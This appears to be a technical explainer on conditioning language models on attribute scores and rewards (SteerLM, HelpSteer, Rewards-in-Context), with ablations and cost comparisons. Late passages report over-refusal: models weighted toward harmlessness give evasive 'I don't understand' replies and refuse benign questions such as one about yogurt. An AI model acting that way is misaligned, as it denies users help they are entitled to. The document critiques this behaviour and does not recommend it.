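Step 1 trains an *attribute prediction model*, a reward model that writes its ratings as text. It reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and predicts the attribute string $v$ one token at a time, with the loss

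$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)\sim D}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t\mid x,y,v_{<t}),$$

where $D$ is Open Assistant with its human ratings. The field names never change, so once the model has learned the format, nearly all of this loss comes from the seven digits. Each digit is a choice among ten options, and the model makes it with the earlier digits in view, so it predicts toxicity after it has already settled on quality. The loss ignores distance. If the right digit is 9, a confident 8 costs as much as a confident 0.

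In step 2, this rater labels the training data by generating the most probable token at each position. It replaces the human ratings in Open Assistant and adds ratings to HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of 348,600 conversations that records only which of two responses a person preferred. Dong and colleagues also added 910 questions and answers about the model's identity.

Step 3 fine-tunes a new copy of the base model to write the responses in the relabeled data. It uses the usual conditioning loss, $-\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t\mid x,v,y_{<t})$, with the string $v$ in place of a single score.

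The training text is the same as in step 1, except that the string comes before the response and the model learns to predict the response. In a longer conversation, each response has its own string, so a user can change the settings from one turn to the next.

Step 4 trains the model on its own outputs. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of values in the annotated data, kept those with quality 9, and drew from them at random. Using only combinations found in the data avoids requests that no response could meet. They put the chosen combinations into training prompts, sampled several responses to each prompt, and had the rater score the responses. Then they trained the model again with the step 3 loss, using the scores the responses received instead of the scores the prompts requested. If a prompt requests quality 9 and the response scores 5, the response becomes an example of a 5,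 so the model doesn't learn to associate 9 with worse responses.

This is one pass of the loop that Quark ran 16 times for toxicity.

### How a rater can beat the labels it learned from

SteerLM trains a model on human ratings and then uses the model's ratings in preference to the originals. Dong and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Crowd workers make mistakes because they misread the instructions or lack the expertise to judge a response. They also differ in strictness, so one person may give full marks to a response that another would give a 7. The model's input includes the text but not who rated it, so it can't reproduce these differences and learns the ratings people typically give to that kind of text.

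Suppose half the responses are good and half are mediocre, and people give a 9 to 60 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the mediocre ones. Then three quarters of the responses people rated 9 are good. A rater that can tell the two kinds apart learns that good responses usually get a 9 and mediocre ones usually get a lower score. Step 2 takes the most probable digit, so every response it labels 9 is good. A model trained on the new labels learns to associate 9 only with good responses, without any new human ratings.

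The gain depends on the errors being random. If most annotators overrate long answers, the rater learns to do the same, and relabeling makes this bias more consistent. Relabeling also discards correct ratings that depend on knowledge the rater lacks, such as a low score from the one annotator who noticed a false claim. Taking the most probable digit can also eliminate the highest score. If good responses got a 9 40 percent of the time and an 8 somewhat more often, the rater would label them all 8.

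### The ablation

Dong and colleagues built the method up in stages on a model with 43 billion parameters and tested each version on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts that range from coding and math to role-play and long documents. GPT-4 scored each answer and ChatGPT-3.5's answer side by side, from 1 to 10. It scored each pair in both orders, and Dong and colleagues averaged the results. The last column gives the model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's.

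| Version | Model's total | ChatGPT-3.5's total | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant without attributes | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7 |
| Human-rated attributes added | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2 |
| Only the 3,400 samples with top human quality ratings | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1 |
| Predicted attributes in place of human ones | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7 |
| HH-RLHF and identity data added | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7 |
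| Step 4 added | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2 |

Adding the labels accounted for 16.5 of the 24.5 points gained overall. But the baseline was weak because it was trained to imitate every answer in Open Assistant, good or bad, without labels to distinguish them. A developer who didn't need steering would at least remove the bad answers before training.

The third version was nearly ordinary SFT on good answers, and it beat the second, which had labels on everything. It still had attribute strings, but quality was 9 in every example, so that field carried no information. Dong and colleagues credit much of SteerLM's success to learning from responses of both high and low quality, yet the score went up when they removed the lower-rated responses and kept the human labels. They take this as agreeing with earlier findings that a little good data beats a lot of bad data, which is hard to reconcile with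 their other claim. The difference of 1.9 points on 80 prompts is too small to show that the lower-rated responses did harm, but they brought no visible benefit.

The jump to 102.7 percent could still support the claim, but it seems to reflect two changes. The labels now came from the rater, and training apparently used the full dataset again, since the finished model did. Dong and colleagues attribute the whole 4.6 points to better labels. Compared with the second version, which also used all the data, the gain is 6.5 points. Bad answers may help only when their labels are accurate, because a bad answer mistakenly scored 9 teaches the model the wrong thing. Testing this would take one more run, trained only on the responses the rater scored highest, which the ablation doesn't include. Keeping the bad episodes had mixed results for the Decision Transformer too.

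Dong and colleagues also point to Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the best Open Assistant responses, without labels. It reached 102.4 percent, slightly less than the smaller SteerLM model. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of training on bad answers.

The last two gains, of 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points, are too small to trust. GPT-4's totals changed by only about 0.2 percent when it scored the same answers again, but that doesn't measure how much the results depend on which 80 prompts are in the benchmark. If the gap between two models' scores varied by one point from prompt to prompt, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. When HH-RLHF was added, the model's own total fell, and its percentage rose only because GPT-4 gave ChatGPT-3.5 lower scores in that comparison.

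GPT-4's bias toward long answers is a bigger problem. The finished model averaged 1,906 characters per answer, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Among the eight models Dong and colleagues compared, the three with the highest scores also wrote the three longest answers, in the same order. ChatGPT-3.5 is the main exception, with the fourth-highest score and the second-shortest answers. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing their source also preferred SteerLM, with an estimated win rate of 59 percent against ChatGPT-3.5, so GPT-4's length bias probably doesn't fully explain SteerLM's higher score. However, the confidence intervals for the two models' ratings overlapped widely, and the volunteers may also have favored long answers.

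These runs all use the same requested string, so they don't test SteerLM's main selling point, control over attribute levels. Dong and colleagues checked separately, on a small scale, whether toxicity and humor follow the requested level.

### HelpSteer's five attributes

A month later, the same group replaced most of the attributes. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that humor in Open Assistant correlated slightly negatively with quality (−0.10) and that creativity correlated only weakly with it (0.34). These attributes matter for a story but not for a summary or a business letter. Models trained on Open Assistant also made factual errors, rambled, and did poorly on tasks that come with a reference text.

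The new dataset has 37,120 responses, which about 200 annotators in the United States rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall.
- Correctness covers both errors and omissions, so a true but incomplete answer loses points.
- Coherence is how clear and consistent the response is.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist.
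- Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt calls for, so two responses of equal length can get different scores.

Written guidelines describe every level of every attribute. In one example for annotators, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and a response that only copies the opening sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The shorter scale also suits the older data better than ten levels did, because Open Assistant's annotators had rated quality, humor and creativity on a five-point scale.

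Wang and colleagues kept four of the old attributes (quality, toxicity, humor and creativity), so the string now had nine fields. They also changed the rater to predict each score as a quantity, with a small output layer for each attribute, and found that this worked better than writing digits. This fits the weakness of the step 1 loss, which treats a slightly wrong score the same as a very wrong one. The model that writes the responses still reads its scores as text. They dropped step 4 because it "provided minimal gains", which is consistent with the half-point difference in the earlier ablation.

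The researchers tested the labels by training Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same Open Assistant conversations labeled with different sets of attributes. MT Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Attributes in the string | MT Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 604 |
| Four from Open Assistant | 6.90 | 825 |
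| Five from HelpSteer | 7.36 | 1,022 |
| All nine | 7.54 | 1,193 |

The score and the length both rise with every row. The default request sets verbosity to 4, which the guidelines describe as "particularly lengthy, wordy", so some of the improvement may come from asking for long answers and having GPT-4 grade them. But the base model and the conversations stayed the same throughout, so this is cleaner evidence than the Vicuna ablation for the claim that labels improve on plain imitation of the same data, though it doesn't compare labels with filtering.

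Wang and colleagues also removed HelpSteer's attributes one at a time. Each removal lowered the score from the full model's 7.54, and removing correctness lowered it the most, to 6.92. They conclude that all five attributes contribute. But the five separate drops add up to 2.29 points, while removing all five attributes at once lowers the score by only 0.64. If the attributes overlap, the separate drops should add up to less than the combined drop, because the remaining attributes can stand in for the missing one. Perhaps the full model's score was high by chance, which would inflate every drop.

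### How well people can use a fixed scale

SteerLM needs a given rating to mean the same thing for every response. Dong and colleagues expected these ratings to cost about a tenth as much as the comparisons for RLHF, partly because each response needs only one rating. Comparing every pair takes 6 judgments for four responses and 36 for nine. These counts alone give a saving of 1.5 to 4 times, and each rating covers several attributes. The rest of the estimated saving depends on not having to collect new data as the model improves.

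In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the same five attributes but measured how well annotators agreed with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To make the ratings more reliable, they then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed most for each response.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement after improvements | Correlation with helpfulness |
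|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.06 |

The original HelpSteer had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 had at least three, drawn from a pool of about 1,000, who rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other so that each score could be checked against the other. About half of all the annotations were discarded. Annotators used the fixed scale better when they had another response to compare, although the scale was supposed to make comparison unnecessary.

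The table also shows that the five attributes aren't equally usable as controls. Correctness and helpfulness get nearly the same scores, so the data contain few examples of one without the other, and a user can't expect to set them independently. Complexity and verbosity are more independent and are natural things for a user to adjust, but annotators agree on them much less.

Ratings do have one advantage for this kind of training, which is that a 4 on one prompt is meant to equal a 4 on another. Wang and colleagues point out that rewards learned from comparisons can't be compared across prompts, which was the problem with Quark's pooled ranking. A model trained to predict ratings avoids this problem. But ratings have a maximum, and once most responses get the top score, requesting it selects very little. Coherence in HelpSteer2, for example, averaged 3.64 out of 4 because newer models nearly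 always write clearly. Quark's ranking doesn't have this limit, since there is always a best fifth however good the pool becomes.

### NVIDIA's support for the method

NVIDIA supported SteerLM with software and models for about a year and a half. Its first release was a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and it also released a smaller one, *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-4k-SteerLM*. Despite its name, the smaller model isn't part of the later Nemotron 3 family. The 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer model came out in November 2023. Users could set attributes such as creativity, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4, according to its accompanying page, *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*. In 2024, NVIDIA released a successor, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, trained partly on HelpSteer2.

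The training code was part of NeMo-Aligner, a library for fine-tuning language models. In May 2024, NVIDIA's *NeMo-Aligner* page listed SteerLM first among its methods, ahead of RLHF. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for the library, covers the first three steps with the nine-field string and leaves out the fourth for simplicity. SteerLM 2.0, a revised version, was added in July 2024.

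NVIDIA's *Changelog* marks NeMo-Aligner as deprecated from the April 2025 release onward and recommends a new library, NeMo RL. NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the old library on May 15, 2025 and archived its code that November. NVIDIA's 2026 list of algorithms for NeMo RL includes PPO, GRPO, several other reinforcement learning methods, SFT and reward modeling, but not SteerLM. A developer could still use SteerLM there, because step 3 is only SFT on text that includes the attribute scores as strings, but would have to write the labeling code or take it from the archive.

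NVIDIA's own models have also moved to reinforcement learning. The 2023 announcement said SteerLM's results showed that techniques like reinforcement learning were "not required for robust instruction tuning". NVIDIA's *Training Approaches* now describes the Nemotron 3 models as trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA used NeMo RL to train Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026. That month it also added a reinforcement learning method for several rewards at once. NVIDIA hasn't published a reason for dropping SteerLM, and the change may reflect the industry's general turn to reinforcement learning as much as any fault in the method.

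The rater stayed in use longer than the model it was built to label data for. A version trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, with a base model of 340 billion parameters, picked the better of two responses 92.0 percent of the time on RewardBench, a test of reward models. This was the best result on record in June 2024. Wang and colleagues also used SteerLM's control over style when making HelpSteer2, requesting random attribute values to get more varied responses for annotators to rate.

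By 2025 the group had moved away from attribute scores for new data as well. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two responses was better and by how much, and used more than 40,000 of these comparisons to train reward models for RLHF. Annotator agreement was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness ratings in the final version of HelpSteer2, though both figures exclude the ratings that differed most from the rest. They also consider Open Assistant, the source of SteerLM's first labels, low-quality by current standards.

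## Decimal reward values in the prompt: Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM's benchmark tests requested top quality and helpfulness together with zero toxicity, but one response can't always have all three. A chatbot that refuses all risky questions is harmless but not very helpful, and users disagree about how much help they would give up for safety. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), aims to serve all of these users with a single model. The method writes each response's actual rewards into the prompt as decimals and then trains with ordinary SFT.

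### One model for every trade-off

The direct way to serve a user with preference weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ is multi-objective RLHF. It adds up the $N$ rewards in those proportions and runs PPO on the total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model, already fine-tuned on good responses. Because the weights are part of the training objective, every new set of weights needs another run and another copy of the model.

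Two methods from 2023 avoid part of this computation. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward with PPO and then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. MODPO replaces PPO with a simpler loss on pairs of better and worse responses, but it still needs a separate model for each set of weights.

| Method | Models needed for $M$ sets of weights and $N$ rewards | Training |
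|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | $M$ | PPO |
| MODPO | $M$ | Loss on preference pairs |
| Rewarded Soups | $N$ | PPO |
| RiC | 1 | SFT |

RiC needs only one model because it doesn't train towards any particular weights. Every scored response is a correct example of the trade-off its own rewards describe, and a large dataset covers many trade-offs. Software converts the weights into rewards to request only after training. Yang and colleagues also argue that the method scales well, since each extra reward adds only a few tokens to the prompt and some time for scoring. That holds if the developer knows all the rewards in advance. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that the developer has to train again to add a reward to a finished model. With Rewarded Soups, the developer needs just one more model for the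 new reward.

### The offline stage

The first stage uses an existing dataset of prompts and responses:

1. Score every response with each of the $N$ reward models.
2. Normalize each reward by subtracting its average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Round the results to one decimal place and append them to the prompt, each after a short label such as "harmless score".
4. Fine-tune the model to predict the response from the extended prompt.

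Reward models use different scales, and normalizing puts them on the same one, so a value of 1.0 always means one standard deviation above the dataset's average for that reward. Like a bucket in Quark, the number compares a response with the rest of the data, but it also preserves the distances between rewards, which ranking discards. As with Quark's pooled ranking, rewards learned from comparisons still aren't comparable across prompts, because normalizing subtracts the same average for every prompt.

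Yang and colleagues keep the bad responses, as SteerLM does, but they use decimals instead of SteerLM's short scale of whole numbers. They suspect that SteerLM's scale makes it harder to generalize to higher rewards.

That generalization matters because the highest values are rare. Normalized rewards run from about −4 to 4, which allows 81 values for one reward and 6,561 combinations for two. The main dataset has 160,000 responses. If a reward followed a normal distribution, about 6,400 of them would be labeled 0.0, about 70 would be labeled 3.0, and only two would be labeled 4.0.

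High values on two rewards at once are even rarer when the rewards conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured this conflict using the same harmlessness and helpfulness models. For pairs of responses from a model with ordinary SFT, the two reward models gave the same response the higher score 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rewards. So a response that scores well on one of these rewards usually scores badly on the other, and the data contain very few responses that score well on both, which is what most users want.

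### The online stage

In the second stage, the model itself writes examples closer to the Pareto front:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each, request the maximum on every reward except one, and a random value on that one.
2. Generate a response to each prompt and score it.
3. Drop every response that falls at or below the 0.7 quantile on all of the rewards. (The 0.7 quantile is the value that 70 percent of scores don't exceed.)
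4. Add examples from the original dataset, half as many as the new ones and filtered in the same way.
5. Fine-tune for another 4,000 steps, with the rewards each response received in its prompt.

The model cannot meet most of these requests. With two rewards, for example, it might be asked for a harmlessness of 4.0 and a helpfulness of 2.5, which probably no response in the dataset achieves. Missing the target does no damage because, as in SteerLM's fourth step, each response is relabeled with the scores it actually receives. RiC sets targets above the scores in the data, unlike SteerLM, which used only combinations already there, in the hope that the new responses will score higher than most of the old ones.

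Yang and colleagues call step 3 *multi-objective rejection sampling*. A response survives if it beats the threshold on even one reward, so the rule is less strict than "0.7 quantile" suggests. If the scores had the same distribution as the data that set the thresholds, the rule would drop 49 percent of responses with two independent rewards, 40 percent with two perfectly opposed rewards, and 70 percent with two that always agreed. The rule removes responses that are mediocre on every reward, but a response in the top 30 percent for harmlessness stays in the training data even if it is the least helpful of all.

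### From preference weights to requested rewards

The finished model's prompt specifies target rewards, while a user's weights express how much the user cares about each objective compared with the others. A weight of 0.7 can't go directly into the prompt, because there it would mean a request for a response 0.7 standard deviations above average. How high a reward to request also depends on what the model can achieve and how much raising one reward lowers another.

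The simplest conversion is linear. It requests

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}),$$

so a weight of 0 requests the lowest reward in the range and a weight of 1 the highest. Yang and colleagues tried this and also derived two alternatives from an optimization problem. Let $z_i$ be the reward that the output obtains, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value and 1 the highest. The problem is to choose the $z_i$ that

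$$\text{maximize}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\lambda_i z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}\le 1,$$

with the further condition that an objective with a larger weight never gets a smaller $z_i$. The constraint works like a budget, and $p$ determines how severe the conflict between objectives is. Take two rewards and set both $\lambda_i$ to 1. With $p=2$, the possible outcomes fill a quarter circle. A full score on one reward leaves nothing for the other, but the model can get 0.71 on both. As $p$ grows, the quarter circle bulges out towards a square, and at $p=\infty$ the model can have the maximum on both. Raising a $\lambda_i$ above 1 lowers the ceiling on that reward.

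For finite $p$ and every $\lambda_i$ equal to 1, the solution takes a few lines. At the best point, a little more of the budget must bring the same gain wherever it goes, since otherwise it would pay to move some. The gain from raising $z_i$ is proportional to $w_i$ and the cost to $z_i^{p-1}$, so $w_i/z_i^{p-1}$ must be the same for every objective. Using up the whole budget then gives

$$z_i=\frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\big(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\big)^{1/p}},\qquad\text{and for } p=2,\quad z_i=\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}.$$

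For $p=\infty$ there is no conflict, and the best choice is the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. That would ignore the user altogether. Yang and colleagues therefore set the $\lambda_i$ by hand, so that

$$z_i=\min(1,\;N w_i).$$

An objective with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum, and any other gets less, in proportion to its weight. Rewards-in-Context uses this rule by default in its experiments. The rule is sensible, but its response to the user comes from the choice of $\lambda_i$, not from the optimization.

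The last step turns each $z_i$ into a number for the prompt, $R_i=r_i^{\min}+z_i(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})$. This treats the reward obtained as a linear function of the reward requested, although Yang and colleagues' tests support only the claim that the two rise together. To keep a few extreme responses from setting the range, they replace the dataset's highest and lowest values with the highest and lowest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, about 4 and −4.

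Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness. The linear map sets the requested rewards to $-4+8\times0.7=1.6$ for harmlessness and $-4+8\times0.3=-1.6$ for helpfulness. For $p=2$, dividing the weights by $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx0.762$ gives 0.919 and 0.394, which map to requested rewards of about 3.4 and −0.8. For $p=\infty$, the requested reward for harmlessness is the maximum, 4.0, because its weight is more than half. Helpfulness has $z=2\times0.3=0.6$, so its requested reward is 0.8.

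| Map | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Two equal weights | Three equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.6 and −1.6 | 0.0 each | −1.3 each |
| $p=2$ | 3.4 and −0.8 | 1.7 each | 0.6 each |
| $p=\infty$ | 4.0 and 0.8 | 4.0 each | 4.0 each |

The linear map does worse because it sets the requested rewards too low. The weights sum to one, so its $z_i$ also sum to one, and each added objective lowers the requests. With equal weights on two objectives, the prompt requests an average response, and with equal weights on three, it requests one that is below average on all of them. The training data contain many average responses, so the model can easily produce one. In the worked example, the requested helpfulness of −1.6 is lower than about 95 percent of the dataset if the rewards are roughly normal, even though the user gave helpfulness nearly a third of the weight. The $p=2$ map keeps the linear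 map's ratio between the $z_i$ but scales them up to the edge of the quarter circle.

The $p=\infty$ map also produces prompts similar to those in the online stage. With two rewards, both set at least one requested value to its maximum, so the model has already been trained on the kind of prompt it will get. The match is looser with three rewards. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 lead to requests of 4.0, −1.6 and −1.6, but the online stage would have set two of the three to the maximum.

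In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object to all methods that rely on weights, including RiC. They argue that users rarely think in such numbers and that it's hard to tell what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. The table adds to the difficulty because the meaning of a weight depends on a map that the user never sees. A developer using RiC can avoid this by skipping the weights and offering a few tested combinations of requested rewards under plain names.

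### The experiments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two text tasks. The first was to answer users' questions. Its training data was 160,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, which SteerLM also used, and its rewards were for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. The second task was to summarize Reddit posts in one sentence, using 14,900 posts. Two of its three rewards predicted which summaries people prefer, and the third measured whether the summary was faithful to the post.

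For each method and set of weights, the researchers generated responses to 2,000 test prompts and averaged each reward. Plotting these averages gives a curve for each method, and a curve further out means better trade-offs. RiC and Rewarded Soups had points for weights at every tenth from 0 to 1, but multi-objective RLHF had only five points because each point required its own model. Later papers, such as *Meta-Aligner* (2026), have reused this setup.

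RiC's curve lay outside those of the two PPO methods, multi-objective RLHF and Rewarded Soups, on all four pairs of rewards tested. Two pairs set helpfulness against harmlessness and against humor, and the other two set faithfulness against each of two preference rewards. Multi-objective RLHF came second and Rewarded Soups third, so averaging parameters apparently reduces quality somewhat. RiC used its online stage on only two of the pairs, for two rounds each. On the other two, humor with helpfulness and the second preference reward with faithfulness, the offline stage alone beat both PPO methods.

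RiC's lead was largest on summaries, and Yang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The original Llama 2 wrote faithful summaries that people didn't much like. SFT on preferred summaries made them more likable but less faithful. Both PPO methods started from that fine-tuned model and never recovered that faithfulness, whereas RiC started from the original model and could still produce faithful summaries on request. If this is right, some of the lead comes from the choice of starting model, and PPO might have done better from a different one.

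Another reason to be careful about RiC's win over multi-objective RLHF is that multi-objective RLHF trains directly for the weighted sum of rewards. A well-trained model should therefore be hard to beat on that sum at the reward weights it was trained with. If RiC beats it, something probably limited PPO, perhaps the KL penalty, which RiC doesn't have, or the single pass over the data.

RiC did better than MODPO on both tasks, in a comparison that covered one pair of rewards per task. MODPO could trade harmlessness against helpfulness, but on summaries it failed to balance preference and faithfulness.

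Yang and colleagues also tested harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together, first with equal weights. For comparison, they included PPO models trained on each reward alone, which scored well on their own reward and poorly on the other two. RiC had the most even scores of the multi-objective methods. They then varied the weights over 13 combinations for RiC and Rewarded Soups, and RiC again had the better front. This experiment also used no online stage, which is impressive because equal weights set a target of 4.0 on all three rewards, and the training data almost certainly contain no response with those scores.

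The method also worked on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, with better results for the larger ones, and on an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5. The two rewards for images were beauty and how small a file the image compresses to. Giving beauty more weight produced more detailed pictures, and giving compression more weight produced plainer ones. The method clearly failed with rewards that rise and fall together, where changing the weights didn't trace out a Pareto front.

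In papers that have used RiC as a baseline since 2025, it has usually lost to the proposed method and had mixed results against older ones. Li and colleagues found it ahead of Rewarded Soups on average over five objectives. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) found it about level with multi-objective RLHF. Lee and colleagues found it behind Rewarded Soups on conversations but ahead on summaries. They also found it far behind the reinforcement learning methods when reward models not used in training scored the conversations.

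### What the training costs

The figures below are for harmlessness and helpfulness, with five sets of weights for multi-objective RLHF.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 623 |
| RiC, offline stage only | 1 | 54 |
| RiC, one online round | 1 | 104 |
| RiC, two online rounds | 1 | 153 |

Yang and colleagues report that RiC uses about 10 percent of the compute of multi-objective RLHF. Most of the saving comes from training one model instead of five. Each PPO model took about 300 GPU hours, and RiC with both online rounds took roughly half that. A developer who needed only one set of preference weights would therefore save about half the compute, and one who needed eleven would save about 95 percent.

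Even the time saved per model depends on the setup. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer GPUs with BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions. Multi-objective RLHF took 101.9 hours for eleven models, Rewarded Soups 18.5 for two, and RiC 20.1. Each PPO model took about 9.3 hours, so RiC took longer than training two. The size of the dataset probably explains most of the change. PPO made one pass over the prompts, and BeaverTails has 30,000 while HH-RLHF has about 160,000. RiC trained for 20,000 offline steps on both. Lee and colleagues' own method, which trains a single model with PPO and puts the weights in the prompt, took 8.95 hours. Reinforcement learning can therefore also produce a single model for all weights, and short training time is a weaker argument for SFT than it was in 2024.

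### Which parts matter

Offline training alone produced a good front in both tasks, and the online rounds pushed it further out. Yang and colleagues show the improvement only as curves, so it's hard to quantify. Each online round added about 50 GPU hours, nearly as much as the whole offline stage. At the offline stage's speed, a round's 4,000 training steps would take only about 11 hours, so most of the time must go into generating and scoring the new responses. A developer with little compute could reasonably stop after the offline stage, as Yang and colleagues did for several of their experiments.

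In the online stage, most of the gain came from fine-tuning on all the new responses, without rejecting any. The rejection step added a little more. Its small effect makes sense, since the rule lets so many responses through and the true rewards in the prompt limit the harm from bad ones. Mixing in original data made no clear difference. Yang and colleagues regard it as optional, though it may keep the model from drifting too far over several rounds.

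Both $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ beat the linear map on both tasks. They performed almost the same, even though at equal weights one requests 1.7 on each reward and the other 4.0. Perhaps the model can't achieve much higher rewards than it already does at the lower request, since there are so few examples near 4.0. If so, solving the optimization problem exactly matters less than requesting higher rewards than the linear map does.

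### What full weight on harmlessness produced

Yang and colleagues show the model's responses to three prompts at different weights. In one, a user wants to use a false identity to get a job as a bank teller. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents the user would need. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice on applying for a job and didn't address the false identity. With full weight on harmlessness, it generated a question about what a "fake identity" was and two statements that it wasn't sure it understood.

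With full weight on harmlessness, the model also gave evasive replies to the other two prompts. When one user asked for pranks involving a pen, it said it didn't understand and asked to hear more. Another user asked whether it was acceptable to use a slur for disabled people as an insult. At equal weights, the model clearly said no and explained that the word was disrespectful, but at full weight on harmlessness, it said it wasn't sure what the user was asking. Most people would consider the clear no at least as harmless as the evasion, and far more useful.

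The reward model is probably part of the cause. Lee and colleagues used the same harmlessness model and found that when harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused even questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them low ones. The problem affected every method they tested, including those based on PPO, so it isn't specific to RiC.

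RiC's maps may make it worse. In multi-objective RLHF, a weight of zero on helpfulness means that training ignores helpfulness, so a response may still be helpful by accident. In RiC, all three maps convert a weight of zero into a requested reward of −4.0. A user who puts full weight on harmlessness is therefore requesting the most harmless and least helpful response possible, and "I don't understand" fits that request well. Putting full weight on helpfulness has more serious consequences, because the prompt then specifies a response as harmful as any in the range, when the user has only said that harmlessness doesn't matter to them.

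Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request harmful rewards, and they recommend extra checks and filters. A developer could more simply prevent the harmful requests that come from the map by setting a floor, such as 0.0, on every requested reward. An objective with no weight would then get an average response instead of the worst one.

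## Training the model to obey the requested score

When a response misses the requested score, Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM relabel it with the score it received, so the model isn't penalized for the miss. Several groups have concluded that training has to penalize mismatches if a developer wants outputs to match the requested score.

In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023) fine-tuned a model to write summaries at a requested reading level. They noted that this training "does not explicitly check" whether the model's own summaries reach that level, so they added PPO with a reward that peaks at the requested readability and falls along a bell curve on both sides.

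### When imitation is too weak

Imitation does aim at the right distribution. With accurate labels, enough data and a perfect fit, the model learns $p(y \mid x, r)$, and every response gets the score the user requested. But the loss gives the model very little reason to get there. Using the score can lower the average loss on a response by at most

$$I(y;r\mid x)=H(r\mid x)-H(r\mid x,y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in nats. The first term is the uncertainty about the score for someone who has seen only the prompt, and the second is what remains after reading the response too. With five equally common scores and a rater that always gives the same text the same score, the limit is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats. If the loss is about 1 nat per token, a 200-token response has a total loss of 200 nats, so a model that ignores the score completely gives up less than 1 percent. Networks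 do learn from gains this small when they have enough examples, or none of these methods would work, but the gain can get much smaller.

Noisy labels lower the limit by raising the second term. If raters give the right one of five scores 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random among the other four, the limit drops from 1.61 to 0.38 nats. Even a model that fits the data perfectly will then produce some responses that miss the requested score, because some training responses labeled 5 deserved a 3. Prompts that predict the score lower the limit by shrinking the first term. If nine in ten responses to a prompt have the same score and the rest share one other score, at most 0.33 nats are left, and the model sees few differently scored answers to that prompt. Rare scores are a problem even with perfect labels, because they affect few training examples. The case for extra training is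 weak when labels are accurate and every prompt has many responses at every score.

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by PPO for training a model to rewrite text at a requested level. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept only those that an automatic check placed at the right level. They measured readability with the Flesch score, which is calculated from word and sentence length and is higher for easier texts.

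| Requested level | Target score | SFT | SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 90 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Middle school | 70 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| High school | 50 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
| College | 20 | 32.3 | 25.7 |

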